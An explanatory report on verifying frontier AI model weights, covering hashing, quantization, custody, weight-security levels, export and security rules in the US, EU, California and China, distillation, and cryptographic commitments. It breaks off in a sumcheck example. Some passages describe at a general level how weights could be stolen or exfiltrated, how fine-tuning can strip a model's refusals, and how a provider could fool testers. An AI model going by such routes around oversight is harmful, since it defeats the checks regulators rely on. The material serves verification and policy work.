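# Verifying the Weights of Frontier AI Models: What Can Be Checked, and What It Would Show

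## What model weights are and what it can mean to verify them

Model weights, also called parameters, are the numbers that determine how an AI model turns an input into an output. Training produces them, and a computer cannot run the model without them. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts a few other learned numbers as parameters, but in policy discussions the two words usually mean the same thing. Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, can have more than a trillion weights. Lv (2026), in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*, reported that the Beijing company Moonshot AI had published a model with 2.8 trillion.

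Many laws and proposals treat the weights as the thing to secure, license, restrict or inspect, since anyone who has the file can run the model. Such rules need a way to check claims about weights. Computer scientists call the party that makes a claim the prover and the party that checks it the verifier. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) applies these terms to companies and governments. The prover might claim that a file is the one a regulator tested, or that no copy of it has left a building, and evidence that settles the first claim may be irrelevant to the second.

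### How training sets the weights and a server uses them

Today's frontier models are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple units. Each unit takes in numbers from the previous layer, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes on a new number. A weight is the strength of one connection between two units.

Training starts from random weights. The training program feeds the network a stretch of text, compares the network's prediction of the next piece with the real one, and measures the error. It then calculates, for every weight, whether a slightly larger or smaller value would have reduced the error, and moves the weight a small step in that direction. In symbols, a weight w becomes w − η × ∂L/∂w, where L is the error, ∂L/∂w is the rate at which the error changes with that weight, and η sets the size of the step. Developers repeat this over billions or trillions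 of examples, and nobody chooses any of the weights individually. According to Bengio and colleagues, this first stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, and building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

Developers then adjust the weights through further training, called fine-tuning, for instance to make a model better at medical questions or more likely to refuse dangerous ones. Anyone else who has the weights can fine-tune them too, and can undo those refusals. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of another, which copies ability without copying weights. Bengio and colleagues cite researchers who did this with as few as 1,000 examples from a stronger model. The weights of the two models may have nothing visibly in common afterwards, and others can copy much of a model's ability this way even if its developer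 keeps the weights perfectly secure.

To answer requests, a server copies the weights from disk into the memory of its AI chips, where they stay unchanged from one request to the next. The server cuts the user's text into short pieces called tokens, turns these into numbers and passes them through the layers, which produce a probability for every token that could come next. The server picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. Many large models use only some of their weights for each token. Moonshot's Kimi K2, for example, has one trillion weights but uses about 32 billion for each token. An altered weight may therefore go unused in most of the answers a tester sees.

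The same weights can also give slightly different outputs for the same input, even when the server's operator is honest. Chips round their results, so the total of a long list of numbers can depend on the order in which they are added, and that order can vary with the load on the machine. Engineers call this nondeterminism, and it complicates any check that compares outputs.

Customers use a deployed system, which includes the weights and everything around them, such as standing instructions, filters, tools, the routing of requests between models, and the computing budget for each answer. Bengio and colleagues, for example, describe GPT-5 as a model and ChatGPT as a system that combines several models with a chat interface, content processing and web access. Two services can run identical weights and still behave differently because other parts of their systems differ.

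Developers also differ in whether they release the weights. The developer of a closed-weight model keeps the weights private and sells access to the model. An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download, run and modify. Some developers of closed-weight models let customers order fine-tuning, and some developers of open-weight models also publish their training data and code. Once a developer releases weights, it can't make them private again, because nobody can recall the copies that others have already downloaded.

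### What a hash proves

A model with one trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, fills about 2 terabytes. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and the common SHA-256 method produces a 32-byte hash whatever the file's size. *Trustworthy AI LLM Scalability Risk Index (LSRI)* (2026) describes how a company could use one. When fine-tuning ends, the developer's software hashes the weights file and signs the hash. Before a server loads the file, it computes the hash again and stops if the result differs from the signed one. If the hashes match, the files are identical bit for bit, because SHA-256 is designed to make it impractical to find two different files with the same hash.

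Changing the least significant bit of one of the trillion weights moves that weight by less than one percent and will almost certainly leave the model's answers unchanged. But the new hash will be completely different from the old one.

Quantization changes nearly all the weights at once by storing each one with fewer bits. This makes a model cheaper to run and slightly changes its behavior. At four bits per weight, the 2-terabyte file shrinks to about 0.5 terabytes and has a new hash. The software company Red Hat made *Kimi-K2-Instruct-quantized.w4a16* (2025) by cutting the weights of Kimi K2 from 16 bits to four. On GSM8K, a test of 1,319 school mathematics problems, the original scored 94.92 percent and the quantized version scored 94.84 percent, a difference of one problem.

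It can be hard to tell which version of a model's weights is the original. Red Hat uses 16-bit weights as its baseline, but the programmer Simon Willison gives the size of Kimi K2 as 1.03 terabytes, or about one byte (8 bits) per weight. Kimi K2 Thinking, a later model with the same number of weights, takes up 594 gigabytes. Moonshot's model card describes it as natively 4-bit, so the small file is the original.

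Quantized copies usually perform nearly as well as their originals. *Optimizing AI Inference Across the Deployment Stack* (2026) summarizes more than 500,000 evaluations of Meta's Llama 3.1 models, in which one 8-bit format caused no measurable loss and 4-bit versions were competitive with 8-bit ones in many uses. In *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* (2026), a 4-bit model with nine billion weights scored 80.0 percent on a set of data-engineering tasks and its 16-bit counterpart scored 81.3 percent, though the paper did not determine whether other abilities had suffered. The losses at four bits depend on the method and the task, according to *Towards Green AI* (2026), and tend to be smaller in larger models.

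Quantization sometimes reduces accuracy severely. *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026) tested a Llama 3.1 model with 70 billion weights. Its accuracy fell from 95.3 to 92.1 percent at four bits, but to 65.1 percent at eight. A related model fell from 94.8 to 11.2 percent at eight bits. The number of bits cannot explain why eight did worse than four, so the quantization method must have mattered. Quantization can also impair a model's safety, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026).

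A matching hash proves that two weight files are identical. A mismatch may mean that someone removed the model's safeguards, or only that someone saved the same numbers in a different order. A verifier who wants to allow harmless variants has to approve each one's hash in advance or find a way to compare how the models behave.

### Six claims about weights

People who speak of "verifying the weights" may have any of six claims in mind.

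| Claim | A concrete question | Does the check need the developer's cooperation? |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Is the file in this data center the one that the developer declared? | Yes for closed weights; no for open weights, given a reference hash |
| Origin | Did the developer train the model on the stated data, with the stated amount of computing? | Yes, for the training history; outsiders can sometimes trace which public model another came from |
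| Properties | Can the model find and exploit unknown flaws in software? | Partly: outsiders can test a public service, but not inspect closed weights |
| Custody | Who holds copies, and could anyone have taken one? | Yes, while the weights are closed |
| Deployment | Did the declared weights produce the answer that a customer just received? | Yes for strong proof, from whoever runs the server; outside tests can give statistical evidence |
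| Absence | Is the developer running another model that it has not declared? | Yes for a thorough check, but the verifier must also look where the developer has not pointed |

In practice, one of these claims can easily be true while another is false or unsettled. A company could show an inspector the declared file and then send most of its customers' requests to a cheaper model, which would make the deployment claim false even though the identity claim is true. Even a complete and accurate record of training would not be enough to determine what the model can do.

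Baker and colleagues give three reasons why testing a developer's public product, without the developer's involvement, is not enough. Such tests miss systems the developer does not offer to the public. A dishonest provider might recognize the tester, perhaps from the wording of the prompts or from an internet address, and serve a better-behaved model. And some questions are about a model's history. If a model helps with an attack, for example, the verifier may want to know whether somebody removed its safeguards or whether they never worked.

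### The evidence for each claim

The main evidence of a model's identity is the hash of its weight file. Anyone can compute the hash of an open-weight model, but the developer of a closed-weight model must give the verifier, or a device the verifier trusts, access to the file. The developer can also publish a commitment, a value that binds it to particular weights without revealing them. If someone has altered the file, the hash no longer matches, and the verifier needs less exact evidence. Casper and colleagues describe watermarks, which a developer plants in a model's weights or behavior to recognize it later, but these are hard to make both durable and inconspicuous.

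Evidence of a model's origin comes mostly from the developer's own records of data, code and intermediate results. Origin matters to regulators partly because of compute thresholds, which are legal cutoffs based on the number of arithmetic operations (FLOPs) used in training. Researchers are developing proofs of training that would let a developer support its records without disclosing them. Some are zero-knowledge proofs, which establish that a statement is true without revealing anything else, including the weights. When two sets of weights are available, statistical tests can indicate whether they were trained independently. Casper and colleagues also cite work that reconstructed a family tree of models from the weights alone.

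A verifier can learn about a model's properties by running tests or examining its internal workings, but these methods may not be enough even with full cooperation. *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by the UN Scientific Advisory Board, warns that even developers find many properties of their own frontier models difficult to verify directly, and that methods for understanding the models' inner workings are not yet reliable enough to convince another party. Tests can prove that a model has a dangerous ability by eliciting it, but they may miss an ability if they prompt the model in the wrong way.

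Evidence of custody comes from access records, security audits and physical inspection. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests keeping the weights in a few data centers, with security that another party can check, but warns that protection against the most capable states could take many years to build. Theft is hard to rule out because a thief can copy the weights and leave the original in place. As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights, though unconfirmed or undisclosed thefts could have occurred.

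Verifiers have the most methods to choose from at deployment. A server's chip can provide an attestation, a signed statement of the software and data it has loaded. It may do this inside a trusted execution environment, a protected area that outside software cannot read or alter. Cloud companies already sell such features, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds a substantial gap between them and attestation that would withstand a state with physical access to the machine. A verifier can also replay a recorded request on a trusted machine to check whether the same weights give the same output, though nondeterminism limits this check. Zero-knowledge proofs can show that an answer came from committed weights. Outsiders can compare a service's answers with those of a known copy of the model, or with the service's own earlier answers, without the provider's help.

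It is hardest to verify that no undeclared weights exist, because inspecting the declared files cannot rule out another file elsewhere. A 2-terabyte copy fits on a pocket-sized drive. Baker and colleagues therefore propose accounting for the chips, which are much harder to hide. The verifier would check that the declared work explains all the computing in known data centers, and would look for hidden data centers with help from whistleblowers, staff interviews, and intelligence agencies. Their scheme covers work that occupies thousands of advanced chips for months, which is enough to catch the training of a new frontier model. It would not necessarily catch someone using a stolen model, because that can take far fewer chips. Red Hat's instructions for the 4-bit Kimi K2, for example, call for eight.

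## Why laws and policy proposals single out weights

The case for controlling weights starts from the fact that training a leading model is slow and expensive, while anyone with access to the finished weights can copy them in hours. RAND, a US research organization, made this case in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), after interviewing 32 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government. To reproduce a model's weights independently, a rival would need the computing power, training data and research that went into them. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief needs only enough chips to run the model and knowledge of its architecture (the arrangement of its layers), which the structure of the weights may reveal. RAND put the cost of running such a model at under half a cent per thousand tokens, so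 $1,000 would have bought at least 200 million tokens, or about 150 million words. AI agents that work for hours use far more tokens than the chatbots of 2024 did, but running them still costs little compared with training.

RAND also argues that weights are easier to guard than the other ingredients. An engineer can memorize an architecture, and many employees need to know it. Developers often collect training data from public sources or buy it from companies that also sell it to others. Very few people need direct access to the weights, because researchers and customers can send requests to a server that runs them.

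The size of the file also helps the defender. A 2-terabyte file takes about four and a half hours to leave a data center at one gigabit per second. If the company caps outgoing traffic at one megabit per second, still enough for about 30,000 tokens of text per second, the same transfer takes about six months. A thief who first quantized the weights from 16 bits to four would still need more than six weeks.

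A leak is as permanent as a deliberate release. RAND knew of at least one leak of a leading model, and arguably a second. In March 2023 somebody posted Meta's LLaMA online after Meta had shared it with approved researchers. In January 2024 the French company Mistral confirmed that a customer's employee had leaked a quantized copy of one of its models. Both leaks began with people who had permission to hold the files, so they are consistent with Bengio and colleagues' finding that no theft of weights had been publicly confirmed. Punishing the person responsible does not retrieve the copies, so lawmakers have mostly tried to prevent copying, through export licenses and duties to keep weights secure.

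A stolen weights file does not include the rest of the deployed system. Some of a service's ability comes from the tools and instructions that make the model useful as an agent, and the thief would have to rebuild those. But they cost much less to rebuild than the weights do, and a thief who wants to misuse the model has no use for the service's filters.

### How weights differ from chips

The main alternative is to control the chips. A company that gives away a chip no longer has it, and one manufacturer, TSMC of Taiwan, makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. An inspector can count the chips in a data center, read their serial numbers and compare the total with the electricity the center uses. Weights can't be tracked this way, because a drive that holds a frontier model looks like any other drive, and a register of weights can list only the copies that somebody has chosen to report.

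Chips, by contrast, reveal little about models. A company can use the same cluster to forecast the weather or to train a model that finds flaws in software. A chip count would also miss the few chips needed to run a stolen model. Controls on chips therefore limit how much computing a country or company can do, while controls on weights limit who can use a particular model. A government worried about both problems has reason to want both kinds of control, and the choice between them has changed as politics has changed.

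### RAND's five security levels

Whether weights are a good control point depends on whether their owners can keep them secure. RAND's report is the standard reference on this question, and many later proposals borrow its five security levels, SL1 to SL5. Each level is the protection needed against one class of attacker.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Rough scale of the attack |
|---|---|---|
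| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Cybercrime groups and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Routine operations by the leading cyber powers | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable cyber powers | 1,000 experts, several years, up to $1 billion |

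To decide which countermeasures belong at each level, RAND compiled 38 ways to steal weights, including password guessing, bribery, malicious code hidden in a supplier's software, and armed break-ins. Experts scored how feasible each method was for each class of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). RAND placed each countermeasure at the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 for the method it blocks. Eight of the 38 methods were probably out of reach for the three weaker classes but feasible for at least one of the two strongest, so a company worried only about criminals can set them aside. Other methods are cheap, and RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a device.

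The scores are rough averages of expert opinion, and the experts agreed much more about criminals than about states. Each score describes a single operation. If each attempt had a 5 percent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 20 independent attempts would be 64 percent (1 − 0.95^20). RAND thinks its estimates may well be too low, since states keep their best methods secret and most of their long-running intrusions go unnoticed for years.

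There is no public, audited record of which security levels the leading labs have reached. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, the speaker guessed that most of them were finishing SL2 and moving toward SL3, with perhaps a few beginning on SL4, but noted that the labs do not publish this information. Anthropic released some details in May 2025, when it announced more than 100 security controls for a new model, including limits on outgoing bandwidth. It designed these to stop criminals and other non-state attackers, but largely not states or sophisticated insiders. If the speaker's guess is about right, a state that made a lab its priority could probably steal that lab's weights.

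Work on the top level has begun with *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a first version of requirements for data centers that could plausibly hold off the most capable states. The commentary *Securing AI from exfiltration* describes a task force building prototypes for such a standard, and security teams at the labs that want better protection but are trying not to slow development. Isolation slows research, which immediately puts a lab at a disadvantage in a race, whereas the benefit is that a theft does not happen.

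### The American rules, 2023 to 2026

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 defined a model weight as a numerical parameter that helps determine a model's outputs. It also required companies to report to the government if they were developing, or planned to develop, powerful models with both civilian and military uses. They had to describe their training plans and safety test results, say who owned and possessed the weights, and explain how they protected the weights from physical threats and hackers. Until the Commerce Department set other criteria, the requirement applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 if the training data consisted mainly of biological sequences. Outside researchers estimated at the time that GPT-4, the best-known model, had taken about 2 × 10^25 operations to train, about a fifth of the general threshold.

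The order also asked for advice on open-weight models. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the Commerce Department, replied in July 2024 that the evidence did not justify restricting them, though future evidence might. It advised the government to collect evidence about their risks and to be ready to act. President Trump revoked the executive order on January 20, 2025, which ended the reporting duty. While the duty was in force, the government relied on the companies' own statements to learn who held which weights, and the order set out no method for checking those statements.

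A week before the revocation, the Biden administration had gone further with the *AI Diffusion Rule*. The rule, issued by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, set up a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips and added model weights to the list of controlled goods as entry 4E091. The entry covered closed-weight models trained with 10^26 operations or more, and companies would have needed permission to send such weights to a broad set of countries (Li, 2025). The rule also covered certain weights produced abroad with advanced chips made using US technology. BIS told cloud providers to treat it as a warning sign if a customer headquartered in certain countries wanted help training a model that 4E091 would cover.

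The rule took effect on January 13, 2025, but companies did not have to comply with most of it until May 15. On May 13, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule, according to *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit office of Congress. The announcement did not repeal the rule, because an agency needs a new rule to remove an old one, and Commerce had only said that it planned to issue one. In the meantime, according to the law firm Pillsbury, companies had to judge for themselves how much risk to take. Some later accounts date the repeal to May 2025 because Commerce's press release described the announcement as a "rescission".

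The replacement took another 18 months. BIS sent a final rule to the White House for review on February 26, 2026, and withdrew it in March (Chemical Facility Security News, *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule*, 2026). By the middle of the year the formal repeal was still only planned, and the law firm Miller Chevalier expected it by the end of the fiscal year in September. So 4E091 was still in the regulations, though unenforced, when the government issued its June 2026 order to Anthropic over Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

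BIS removed the entry on November 19, 2026, when it published an interim rule in the Federal Register. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the new rule deletes most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including 4E091. It also requires exporters to get a license for chips if they know the chips will go into a data center that provides a significant amount of computing to certain foreign companies. These are companies that are based, or whose ultimate parent is based, in China, another country under a US arms embargo, or Macau.

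"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. That measure multiplies a chip's trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's 2022 H100 chip scores 15,832, so the limit equals about 760 of them. Running at 40 percent of top speed, that many would take over ten years to perform 10^26 operations. The new control therefore applies to customers who could not train a model near the old threshold in any reasonable time, but who could run a large one for many users.

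American export policy has thus gone back to focusing on chips. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, an analysis from December 2026, describes the United States as now having to choose between bargaining with China and strictly enforcing controls on chips and computing. Chip controls have a practical advantage, since customs officers can stop a shipment of chips. But the new control would not prevent a Chinese company that obtained a copy of an American model's weights from running it on chips it already owned.

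### Security duties in Europe and California

European and Californian rules require developers to protect their weights but do not restrict exports. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Providers of such models must adequately protect them, and the buildings and machines that house them, against attack. Providers can show compliance by following the voluntary Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it.

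Signatories to the Code's safety chapter must state which attackers they intend to stop, including at least insiders and outsiders who do not work for a state. The Code lists suitable measures, such as encrypting stored copies of the weights and keeping an internal register of every device and location that holds them. This duty does not apply if a model is less capable than at least one whose weights anyone can download. The exemption makes sense because a thief would gain little from stealing a model worse than a free one, but it also means the duty can lapse when a competitor publishes the weights of a better model.

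California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its strictest requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish and follow a safety framework that explains, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorized changes or transfers, and they can face penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The law also requires reports of critical safety incidents, but a theft of weights counts as one only if it leads to death or injury, so this provision doesn't require a company to report a theft it discovers before anyone has used the model.

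Under both systems, the company chooses and describes its own security measures. A regulator would still need an audit to check whether the register of copies was complete, and even an audit could miss an unauthorized copy.

### China's draft of October 2026

China's Ministry of Commerce (商务部, 2026) and the Ministry of Science and Technology published their own proposal on October 16, 2026. It would add 40 entries, 23 of them in AI, to the catalogue of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a license. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) presents the draft as a move in China's competition with Washington. The ministry calls it routine and says it does not target any country.

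An annex contains the technical thresholds, which Rong (荣, 2026) sets out in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, an article for the Chinese magazine South Reviews. The draft restricts the core technology of any large model that was trained with at least 10^26 operations, has at least 2 trillion parameters, or ranks among the world's ten most capable models. It also restricts models that are trained on "important" Chinese data and offered as a service, and bans the export of models trained on "core" data, a more sensitive class.

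The draft covers model technology, not just weights. But a company cannot run a model on a server abroad without copying the weights there, and the ministry counts such deployment as an export. In *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (Xie and Huang [谢 and 黄], 2026), a report for the state news agency Xinhua, a ministry spokesperson said the controls depend on whether restricted technology moves out of China. Foreign customers can therefore keep using a Chinese model through an app, a website or a programming interface (API). A company that installs its model in its own cloud abroad would need a license, but would get it automatically.

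The draft treats open-weight models most leniently. It excludes technology that is already public, and new open-source releases would qualify for almost immediate approval, according to 央视新闻's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), an interview published by the state broadcaster's news service. Rong names three Chinese models above 2 trillion parameters: Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and ERNIE 5.0. The restriction doesn't cover the published versions of the first two, but it does cover ERNIE 5.0, Baidu's closed model. Baidu would need a license to install it for one customer in Singapore, although Moonshot has already made Kimi K3 publicly available worldwide. The old American rule had the same gap, because it covered only closed weights. A license requirement cannot control copies that are already public, and the Chinese ministry also says it wants to encourage open-source development.

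The comment period ran until November 15, 2026. From the day of the announcement until the revised catalogue takes effect, exporters must register before they transfer ownership of a listed technology, license it for use abroad or come under foreign control. Rong links the tighter rules to Manus, a Chinese developer of AI agents that moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025 and then agreed to sell itself to Meta. Beijing blocked the sale in April 2026. A takeover can give a foreign company control of a model's weights even if nobody copies a file, so a check on data crossing the border would not detect it.

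*China won't stop its AI from going global* (ChinaTechNews.com staff, 2026) reports, citing an account linked to the state broadcaster, that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed their registration by October 22. *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) quotes the same account as saying that AI companies could carry on with business as usual. According to the ministry's announcement, the registration mainly asks for the two parties, the destination, the technology and its purpose, and the expected price. The announcement does not list a hash of the weights, so an official could not use these details to confirm that a company sent the model it had registered.

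### One model under five rules

Suppose that a company has trained a closed-weight model with 1.2 trillion parameters, using 8 × 10^25 operations, and that the model ranks seventh in the world. The model reaches only 80 percent of the operations threshold and 60 percent of the parameter threshold in China's draft, but its rank alone would make it a restricted model. The old American rule would have let the company send the weights anywhere, because it was based only on operations.

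| Rule | What brings a model in | The example model |
|---|---|---|
| US executive order of 2023 (revoked in 2025) | More than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for biological models | Not covered |
| US entry 4E091 (never enforced; removed in November 2026) | Closed weights and at least 10^26 operations | Not covered |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | More than 10^25 operations | Covered, though the Code's security duty lapses if a better model has public weights |
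| California's SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | Not covered |
| China's draft of October 2026 | At least 10^26 operations, at least 2 trillion parameters, or a place in the top ten | Covered by its rank alone |

An inspector would have to check the three Chinese criteria in very different ways. The number of parameters is the easiest to check, because anyone with the file can count them.

The file does not show how many operations the training took. A common estimate is 6 × N × D, where N is the number of weights the model uses for each token and D is the number of tokens in the training data. The 6 counts the approximate operations per weight for each token: two when the model makes a prediction (a multiplication and an addition) and four when the training program calculates the corrections. If the example model uses 200 billion of its weights for each token and its developer trained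 it on 67 trillion tokens, the total is 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (6.7 × 10^13), or about 8 × 10^25. Training on 84 trillion tokens would have taken the total past 10^26, but the file would have been the same size. The inspector would have to rely on the developer's training records, or on proof that those records are true.

A model's rank can change even if its weights stay the same. If competitors released four better models next month, the example model would drop to eleventh place and the restriction would no longer apply. Rank also depends on who tests the model and how much computing it may use for each answer. A company that wanted to export freely could keep its best model off the public leaderboards until it had sent the weights abroad.

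### Copying ability without copying weights

A competitor that can obtain a model's abilities by asking it questions may not need the weights. On September 8, 2026, the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued a joint advisory about distillation by Chinese companies, naming DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. According to MeriTalk, the agencies said the companies had extracted billions of tokens through millions of exchanges with Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) quotes the advisory as calling distillation the "critical core" of the companies' strategy for developing models. The agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate research technique, as Intelligence Community News' *NSA, FBI, and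 CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns* notes, but they object to its use to extract abilities that American companies have restricted.

This objection is serious because buying a model's outputs can cost far less than training a frontier model. At $15 per million tokens, ten billion tokens would cost $150,000. A developer could meet every requirement of SL5 and still sell those tokens to a competitor through its ordinary service. RAND listed distillation among its 38 methods, but securing a data center does little to stop information from leaving in answers to paying customers. Export rules for weights don't prevent this either. China's draft exempts API access, so a foreign company could distill a restricted Chinese model without anyone needing an export license.

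Defenders of weight security can reply that distillation supplies only part of what a competitor needs. Moonshot says it trained Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens, and ten billion tokens are less than 0.1 percent of that. The competitor still needs a capable model to start from, chips to train it, and engineers who know how to use the answers. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) makes the more modest claim that distillation may spare competitors the full cost of developing abilities such as reasoning and coding.

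The developer can also see the requests arrive, look for large groups of accounts that ask similar questions, and close those accounts or limit what they receive. Stealing the weights also makes distillation easier, because a thief can run the model out of the developer's sight, remove the safeguards, and generate as much training data as the available chips allow.

How well developers can stop distillation in practice is less certain. Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, doubted that U.S. government plans would trouble Chinese labs much. A distiller can spread its requests over many accounts and buy access through intermediaries, and a developer that blocks accounts too readily will lose honest customers. On this evidence, securing the weights prevents the worst outcome, an exact copy held by someone the developer cannot monitor. It does much less to preserve a lead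 over competitors, and a law that relies on it for that purpose will probably fall short.

### How well compute thresholds track ability

Most of these laws use the number of training operations to decide which weights matter, and critics argue that this number is too weak an indicator of what a model can do. Kimi K2, for example, uses 32 billion weights for each token and was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, so the formula gives about 3 × 10^24 operations. That is 3 percent of the American threshold and less than a third of the European one, yet K2 was among the strongest open-weight models when Moonshot released it in July 2025.

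Better training methods also make a fixed threshold less effective over time. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had been halving about every eight months. If that pace continued, a developer in November 2026 could have matched a 10^26-operation model from January 2025 with about 1.5 × 10^25 operations, and the old American rule would not have covered the newer model. Distillation has a similar effect, because the computing counted for the student's training does not include what went into its teacher. The threshold also leaves out the computing that a model uses when it answers, although many models can solve harder problems when given more time.

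Supporters of thresholds mostly accept this and defend a narrower use, in which the threshold only determines who has to report or undergo closer study. A developer can estimate a model's training operations before training begins, when its abilities can't yet be tested, and a high threshold spares universities and small companies. Lawmakers can also provide for corrections. The European Commission can designate a model as a systemic risk even if it falls below 10^25 operations, and SB 53 directs a state agency to review the law's definitions every year. This defense works better for a duty to report than for an export license, because a model wrongly exempted from a license may leave the country for good.

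Counting parameters does not solve the problem. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, which is below China's limit, but Rong places it in the global top ten. If DeepSeek had kept the weights private, China's draft would have covered the model because of its rank, just like the example model. This ranking test, which DIGITIMES highlights in its headline *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026), is the clearest difference between the draft and the American rule.

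The Chinese draft defines its entries on AI agents mainly by what the agents can do. According to Rong, one entry covers technology that lets an agent break a job into 20 or more steps, with at least 80 percent accuracy in the planning and at least 90 percent success on the individual steps. These thresholds are closer to what a government worries about, but they are hard to apply. If each of 20 steps succeeds 90 percent of the time and the failures are independent, the agent completes the whole job about 12 percent of the time. Testing an agent on slightly easier jobs, or using different tools with the same weights, could change whether it meets the thresholds.

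## Mathematical proofs that a computation used particular weights

When a regulator tests an agent against thresholds like China's, the result matters only if the company then exports or serves the same weights. Few developers of closed-weight models would hand over the file to show that the weights match, but cryptography offers another way. The developer publishes a commitment to its weights and later proves, without revealing them, that a particular answer or test score came from them. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, call such methods verifiable computing and note that checking a proof typically takes much less work than repeating the calculation.

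### Committing to eight blocks of weights

A hash of the whole weights file commits the developer to those weights, but a verifier needs the whole file to check it. A Merkle tree lets the verifier check one block of weights at a time. Suppose the developer divides its weights into eight blocks, W1 to W8.

1. It hashes each block, which gives eight hashes, h1 to h8.
2. It joins neighboring hashes and hashes each pair. The hash of h1 and h2 together is h12, and the other three are h34, h56 and h78.
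3. It does the same again, which gives h1234 and h5678.
4. It hashes those two together. The result is the root, and the developer publishes these 32 bytes as its commitment.

Now the verifier asks to see block 3. The developer opens it by sending W3 and the hashes h4, h12 and h5678. The verifier hashes W3 to get h3, combines h3 with h4 to get h34, combines h12 with h34 to get h1234, and combines h1234 with h5678 to get a root. If this root equals the published one, W3 is the block that the developer committed to. To pass off a different block, the developer would have to find two different inputs with the same hash, which a good hash function makes impractical.

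Doubling the number of blocks adds only one hash to each opening. A 2-terabyte file cut into one-megabyte blocks has two million blocks, and the developer can open any one by sending it with 21 hashes, which add 672 bytes.

A plain Merkle tree does not keep the weights fully secret. The verifier sees every block that the developer opens, and anyone can test a guess about a small block's contents by hashing the guess and comparing the result with the block's hash. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *zkLLMPoT* that such guessing is a real danger for quantized weights, which can take only a few values. The developer can prevent it by mixing a secret random number into each block before committing to it.

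A commitment prevents the developer from changing its weights later without detection, but it does not show which weights they are. For a closed-weight model, the regulator has to connect the root to something it knows, for instance by having the developer publish the root before the regulator's own tests begin.

### What a proof of inference establishes

Inference is the running of a trained model on an input. Gong, Liu and Li (2026), in *Hollow-LLM Attack*, set out exactly what a proof of inference covers. Four things are public: the model's architecture A, the input x, the output y and the commitment C. The weights W stay private. A valid proof establishes that

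there exist weights W such that W matches C, and A running with W on input x produces y.

If the proof is also zero-knowledge, the verifier learns nothing else about W. A proof can be short without being zero-knowledge, but Allen and colleagues complain that people in the cryptocurrency business often call any short proof "ZK".

The input x has to include everything the model received. If a provider adds private instructions to each customer's question, the proof must cover those too, or it will apply to a different calculation from the one that produced the answer. A server also usually picks each token at random from the model's probabilities. A proof can cover this step if the random numbers come from a seed that the provider did not choose.

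### How a long calculation becomes a short check

Most of a model's arithmetic consists of long sums. Many proof systems check these with the sumcheck protocol, which dates from the early 1990s. For example, a prover might claim that the numbers 3, 5, 2 and 7 add up to 17. The prover and the verifier both treat the four numbers as values of one formula, T(a, b) = 3 − a + 2b + 3ab, which gives 3, 5, 2 and 7 when a and b are each 0 or 1.

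1. The prover adds up T(a, 0) and T(a, 1) and sends the result, 8 + a. The verifier puts in a = 0 and a = 1, gets 8 and 9, and confirms that they add up to 17.
2. The verifier picks a random value for a, say 4. Since 8 + 4 = 12, the prover must now show that T(4, 0) + T(4, 1) = 12.
3. The prover sends T(4, b) = −1 + 14b. At b = 0 and b = 1 this gives −1 and 13, which add up to 12.
4. The verifier picks a random b, say 10. The prover must now show that T(4, 10) = 139, and does so by opening its commitment at that single point.

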